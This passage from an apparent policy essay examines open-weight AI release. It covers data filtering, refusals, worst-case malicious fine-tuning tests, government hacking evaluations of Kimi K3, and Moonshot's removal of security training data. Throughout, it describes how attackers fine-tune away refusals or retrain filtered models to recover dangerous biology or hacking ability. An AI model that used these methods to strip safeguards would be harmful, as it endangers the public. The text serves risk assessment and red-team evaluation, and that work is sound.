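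Their explanation is that a token-filtered model only has to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text. That distinction helps much less within the missing subject, where everything is unfamiliar. Simple detectors trained on the models' activations separated medical from non-medical text about as well in filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

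The two findings are therefore compatible. Lee and colleagues' models had to separate dangerous biology from closely related ordinary virology, a much finer distinction than the one Rathi and Radford's models had to make between medicine and everything else.

Earlier research on toxic language seems to favour keeping harmful material in the training data. Both teams cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) by Kenneth Li and others, which found that models trained on more toxic text were easier to steer away from it afterwards. Rathi and Radford argue that this doesn't contradict their result, because toxic text uses words that any model has seen in other contexts, so a model that has read little of it can't recognise it by unfamiliar vocabulary.

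A developer who filters out virology can probably still teach the model to decline the whole subject. But if the model is meant to help virology students and refuse only the dangerous part, the developer may have to leave that part in the weights, where fine-tuning can recover it.

### Do defenders lose more than attackers?

Campbell and colleagues argue that refusals hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can choose a model without safeguards or fine-tune the refusals away, while a defender often must use whatever safety-tuned product their organisation allows. Results from biology show that permissive models are easy to find. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 dangerous prompts, and combining six models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind closed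 ones. It concludes that even the strictest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available.

However, BioTIER records whether a model supplies what the user asked for without checking whether the answer is correct, so the answers it counts may not be useful. Anthropic defends its broad blocks by arguing that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities they couldn't find anywhere else, and that a single misuse in biology could be catastrophic. It adds that sophisticated attackers disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research, which a narrow filter would miss. This is the company's assessment of its own product, but the general point is sound, because a four-month lead matters if the newest models can do something dangerous that older ones can't.

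The effect of a refusal then depends largely on how far the restricted model is ahead of the alternatives. If an open-weight model does the job equally well, as in Quick's test, a refusal protects almost nobody, and a user who is free to switch loses only a little time. If only the restricted model can do the job, a refusal gives real protection, but legitimate users lose something they can't replace. Vetted access matters most in that case, so a slow or narrow vetting programme does the most damage there.

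The defenders' argument is also stronger in computer security than in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw before an attacker does can often fix it within days, so denying defenders the best tools leaves systems exposed to flaws they could have fixed. Knowing how someone might alter a virus doesn't lead to a vaccine nearly as quickly, so a provider has more reason to accept wrongful refusals in virology.

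## What this means for releasing open weights

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 in June 2026 and bring it back with a new classifier. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall or monitor the copies, and whoever runs a copy decides which safeguards to keep.

Tse and colleagues had to depart from an earlier risk framework when they wrote one for open-weight models. The earlier framework relied on a provider to check users' identities, restrict an API's inputs and outputs, and oversee where people deploy the model. The new one relies more on pretraining and on the wider ecosystem, meaning everyone else who can prevent or limit harm.

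### What people gain from open weights

Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, but it describes open-weight models without dangerous capabilities as "a public good". Users pay only for the computing needed to run them, and a hospital can use one without sending patients' records to another company.

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives broader reasons for releasing weights. The company, which has released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, points out that every model carries its developer's assumptions and biases, which people who have the weights can examine and change. It adds that without strong open models, expertise in training could become concentrated in a few companies.

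Much safety research depends on open weights too. Because researchers could study the weights directly, they learned that a model's refusals can depend on a single direction in its activations and on the first few tokens of its answer. Defenders also build on open weights, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned its gpt-oss models into classifiers that other developers can use as safeguards.

Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that wide access favours defenders in computer security, because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before releasing it. But Saxe notes that attackers can remove an open model's safety training and then fine-tune it for attacks. The argument is therefore stronger for hosted models, where a provider can give defenders access and still watch for abuse.

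*Open Questions On Open Weights* reports that more than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Meta, have signed a public letter backing open weights. Anthropic did not sign it. Anthropic agrees that openness strengthens competition and gives customers more control, but disputes that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Its main counterexample is biology, where someone might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while a defence takes years. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips that run open ones.

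### Attacking the model before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as an attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. This goes further than fine-tuning on scientific papers, because the model practises using its knowledge and can look up what it doesn't know. The browser would be especially important in testing a filtered model.

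The altered model did worse than o3, a leading closed OpenAI model at the time, which was below the company's High threshold in both subjects. The team compared it with other open-weight models and concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological abilities available to the public. According to OpenAI, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the larger gpt-oss model on most of the biology tests. These results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

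*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of troubleshooting and tacit knowledge (know-how that people rarely write down). On that test, at least, the argument for release depended less on the gap between the two models than on OpenAI's judgement that neither was dangerous enough to rule out release.

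OpenAI used its own advanced training software for the attack, which few outsiders could have matched, so the test was fairly cautious for its time. But o3 is now far behind the leading models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that by September 2026, OpenAI was restricting the strongest hacking abilities of its newer Astra model to a limited group of testers. The open-weight comparison is also out of date, because Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the models that performed about as well as gpt-oss, has much stronger successors.

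Newer models don't make gpt-oss itself more capable, so none of this shows that the 2025 decision to release it was wrong. But it does mean a developer can't justify a release today by showing that its model does no better than o3. Attack methods also improve after a release. Someone could now retrain gpt-oss with better data and an AI agent to do the programming, so even a careful worst-case test doesn't set a permanent upper limit on what a released model can be made to do.

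### Compared with what?

OpenAI's comparison with other open-weight models is a marginal-risk argument. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as how much a release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose to society. By this reasoning, withholding a model does little for safety if people can already download an equally dangerous one.

Thinking Machines Lab used this reasoning for Inkling. It tested the model in-house, gave four outside organisations early access, and ran a fine-tuning study to find the worst case. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company also considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, since a model can be easier to customise than its rivals without being more capable.

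The weakness of the argument is that every release changes the baseline for the next one. Suppose each of ten releases makes a certain attack 5 per cent more likely than it was before. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but together

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

so the attack is now 63 per cent more likely. The International AI Safety Report gives the same warning that small increases can add up. A developer can guard against this by also setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, and keeping to it even if competitors release something worse.

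It also matters whether the baseline is an open or a closed model. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. Last spring's closed models came with account checks and classifiers, and their providers could ban users. A developer would leave out that difference by arguing that its open model only matches what those models could do.

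The release of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, provides some evidence about what happens when a capable hacking model becomes freely available. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it about as capable at hacking as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview. More than a month after the release, Lambert saw little public evidence of harm and wrote that an open-weight Mythos would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical software vulnerabilities followed in October.

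Lambert largely stands by the claim but is less comfortable with the word "fine", and now expects an expensive period of adjustment for the software industry. Defenders searching with closed models may have found many of the flaws disclosed in October, so those disclosures are inconclusive. Epoch AI provided more direct evidence by using GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. An attacker would still have to get people to visit the page, but the model had done much of the skilled work.

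### What governments found in Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that a released model's own safeguards may contribute little. Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Between those dates, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and scores how close the model gets to a full exploit. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The second test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

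| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best |

K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the network. Its lower skill limited what it could do far more than its refusals did. The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the closed US models to measure their full ability, but those safeguards are normally on when people use the models.

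The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The simulated network had no active defenders and deliberately included a route to the target, so the result is weak evidence of what K3 could do against a well-protected company.

K3 also outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking in June. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average. K3's ability was therefore new among open models, though closed models already had it. Moonshot went ahead with the release, and The Decoder (2026) reported that the weights were on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site.

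### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

In late October, Moonshot AI introduced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and took an unusual step to limit its hacking ability. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with much more post-training. Maier (2026) summarises the company's account of the safeguards in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training increased. It traced the improvement to security tasks in reinforcement learning and to text about security in the data for mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. For the open release, the company removed the security material from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. Maier concludes that nobody had deliberately trained the model to hack, although the security tasks must have pushed it somewhat in that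 direction.

Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. Its in-house test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must achieve arbitrary code execution within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives two other models' scores for comparison.

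| Model | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5 |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But without it, the model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the increase. Extra attempts might make up much of that. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a fourth would raise the released model's score to

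1 − 0.19^(4/3) ≈ 89 per cent

which is close to the other version's score after three. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the tasks that remain unsolved after three attempts are likely to be the hardest.

The 81 per cent figure is also not comparable with the governments' results. K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench but did so on a third of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test, which suggests that Moonshot's test is easier. However, Moonshot's test does compare results with and without the removal, and developers rarely publish such comparisons.

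The timing probably explains part of the small effect. K3.1 Pro starts from K3, so it inherits whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering medical text worked much less well when it began partway through training than when it began at the start. The effect may also be small because exploiting software depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

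TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. Moonshot had promised them by 4 November and essentially kept to that schedule. No outside group appears to have published a test of how much fine-tuning would restore the removed ability. Such a test would be useful, but the removal lowered the score on Moonshot's benchmark by fewer than ten points. The 81 per cent that the model keeps matters more, and an attacker can use it without fine-tuning.

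Moonshot says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It argues that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Those models are the weaker baseline because they come with a provider's controls. The removal looks more useful in a comparison with open models. K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open model on Moonshot's test, but would have scored above it without the removal. Moonshot reported all four scores itself, and readers can't check them.

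### Is it enough to make misuse harder?

K3.1 Pro had only a late and partial filter. But Kyle O'Brien, lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, now argues that even thorough filtering is not enough on its own for open weights. *Deep Ignorance* had already shown that an attacker can fine-tune a filtered model on the missing subject or supply the information in the prompt. O'Brien now takes both attacks more seriously than he did then.

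AI agents have weakened the argument that the second attack adds little. That argument seemed right in summer 2025, because someone who could find the right papers for the model could also read them. But agents can also do much of the work that comes after the reading. O'Brien, a capable programmer, still gets a great deal of help from agents that run experiments day and night. A filtered model with the right papers might similarly help someone who could find them but not turn them into a working plan.

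O'Brien wants developers to look for methods that stop an open-weight model from later learning a dangerous subject or reasoning about it from a document. No one has a reliable method yet, and even circuit breaking failed when an attacker combined fine-tuning with a document on the subject. Thinking Machines Lab also treats filtering as an open research question, because a capable model may work out what its developer removed.

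The case for filtering is that it can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Retraining a filtered model takes little computing power, but an attacker also has to collect suitable text and check whether the model's answers are correct. Suppose 1,000 people would ask an unfiltered model for help with a dangerous virus, but only 50 of them would retrain a filtered one. Filtering would then prevent 95 per cent of the attempts, at least until one of the 50 shared a retrained copy with the other 950.

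The value of filtering therefore depends partly on how long it takes for a retrained copy to appear, and on what defenders can do in the meantime. A few months is long enough to patch many software flaws, but Moonshot's results suggest that filtering does little for computer security unless the developer accepts a model that is worse at programming. In biology, filtering can remove more of the dangerous knowledge, but the delay is less useful, so filtering helps mainly by stopping people who could never do the retraining.

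O'Brien's conclusion is compatible with the case for filtering. Filtering is worth doing if it only slightly reduces a model's general ability, but developers shouldn't treat it as a reason to release a model that would be unacceptable after retraining. A worst-case test like OpenAI's can check whether a model would become unacceptable, provided the testers give the filtered model both the missing text and a search tool.

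### Three ways to publish a model

A developer can publish the full weights with refusals, publish weights trained on filtered data, or publish a general model and withhold a module, a key or an external store. The designs differ in how a vetted virology laboratory gets the knowledge and in how much damage a single leak does.

| What the developer publishes | How the laboratory gets the knowledge | What one leak does |
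|---|---|---|
| Full weights with refusals | It already has it | Nothing remains secret |
| Filtered weights | It retrains its own copy | A shared retrained copy gives everyone the knowledge |
| A core without its module | It receives the module or uses it on the provider's computers | The module completes every copy of the core |
| Locked weights without the key | It receives the key | The key unlocks every copy |
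| A core without its store | It sends queries to the provider | The documents work with any capable model |

A model that keeps its dangerous knowledge but is trained to refuse dangerous requests is the simplest to produce and the most useful to download. Releasing its weights is suitable only if the developer would accept releasing the same model with no refusals at all.

Filtered weights make an attacker work harder to get dangerous knowledge, though an attacker who has the right papers can train the model on them. A laboratory can likewise train its own copy on its own papers, without asking permission or sending confidential data to a provider, so filtered weights are more useful to laboratories than one might expect.

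Holding a module back saves the laboratory that work and lets the developer decide who receives it. Anthropic mentions its modular training research with AE Studio as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But at best, the public core is about as hard to retrain as a filtered model. If the laboratory downloads the module, the developer can't recall that either. If the module stays on the provider's computers, the laboratory loses the privacy that made open weights attractive. A module trained with the original core might also work less well with a copy that someone has fine-tuned. Nobody has tested this on a released model.

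Releasing locked weights is the riskiest option, because everyone who downloads the file also gets the dangerous knowledge, though locked. If someone found a way to break the lock years later, it would work on every copy. A store outside the model is easier to manage, since the provider can refuse queries and correct entries, but an attacker with similar documents can build another one.

A developer doesn't have to choose among these options at the outset. Casper and colleagues list staged deployment among the methods that need more research, because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and change its plans before full release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness tied to testable safety criteria.

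In Thinking Machines Lab's more detailed version, a few defenders first get hosted access to find and fix weaknesses. Vetted groups then fine-tune the model on the provider's computers, and selected safety researchers study its internal workings. Monitored public access follows, and the weights come last, if at all. Each stage produces evidence for the next, and the provider can revoke access until it releases the weights. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet settled what evidence should justify each step. Monitoring public use can't show everything people will do without monitoring, so it doesn't replace a fine-tuning test.

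### What laws and codes require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers who release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from several documentation duties. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of those models must carry out adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how they can comply.

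K3.1 Pro probably exceeds that threshold. TechNode reports that it uses about 104 billion parameters at a time. At six operations per parameter for each token, its training would pass 10²⁵ operations after

10²⁵ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

and developers have trained other large models on more than that. Its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, also lists the company's own licence, so even a smaller model on the same terms might not qualify for the exemption.

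These duties are harder to meet once the weights are public. A developer can still report an incident, but it can't correct the copies that caused it. It therefore has to do most of its work to reduce risk before release.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents. It doesn't prohibit open weights. In July 2026, Anthropic cited reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Anthropic opposes such a ban, arguing that legitimate US businesses are not the most likely to misuse a model. It wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, but concedes that this would work only if other countries, including China, took part.

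China proposed rules of its own in October. According to AsiaOne, the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and would restrict exports of AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. If publishing weights online counts as exporting them, the rules could affect models such as K3.1 Pro, which was able to exploit most of the flaws it was given in Moonshot's own test.
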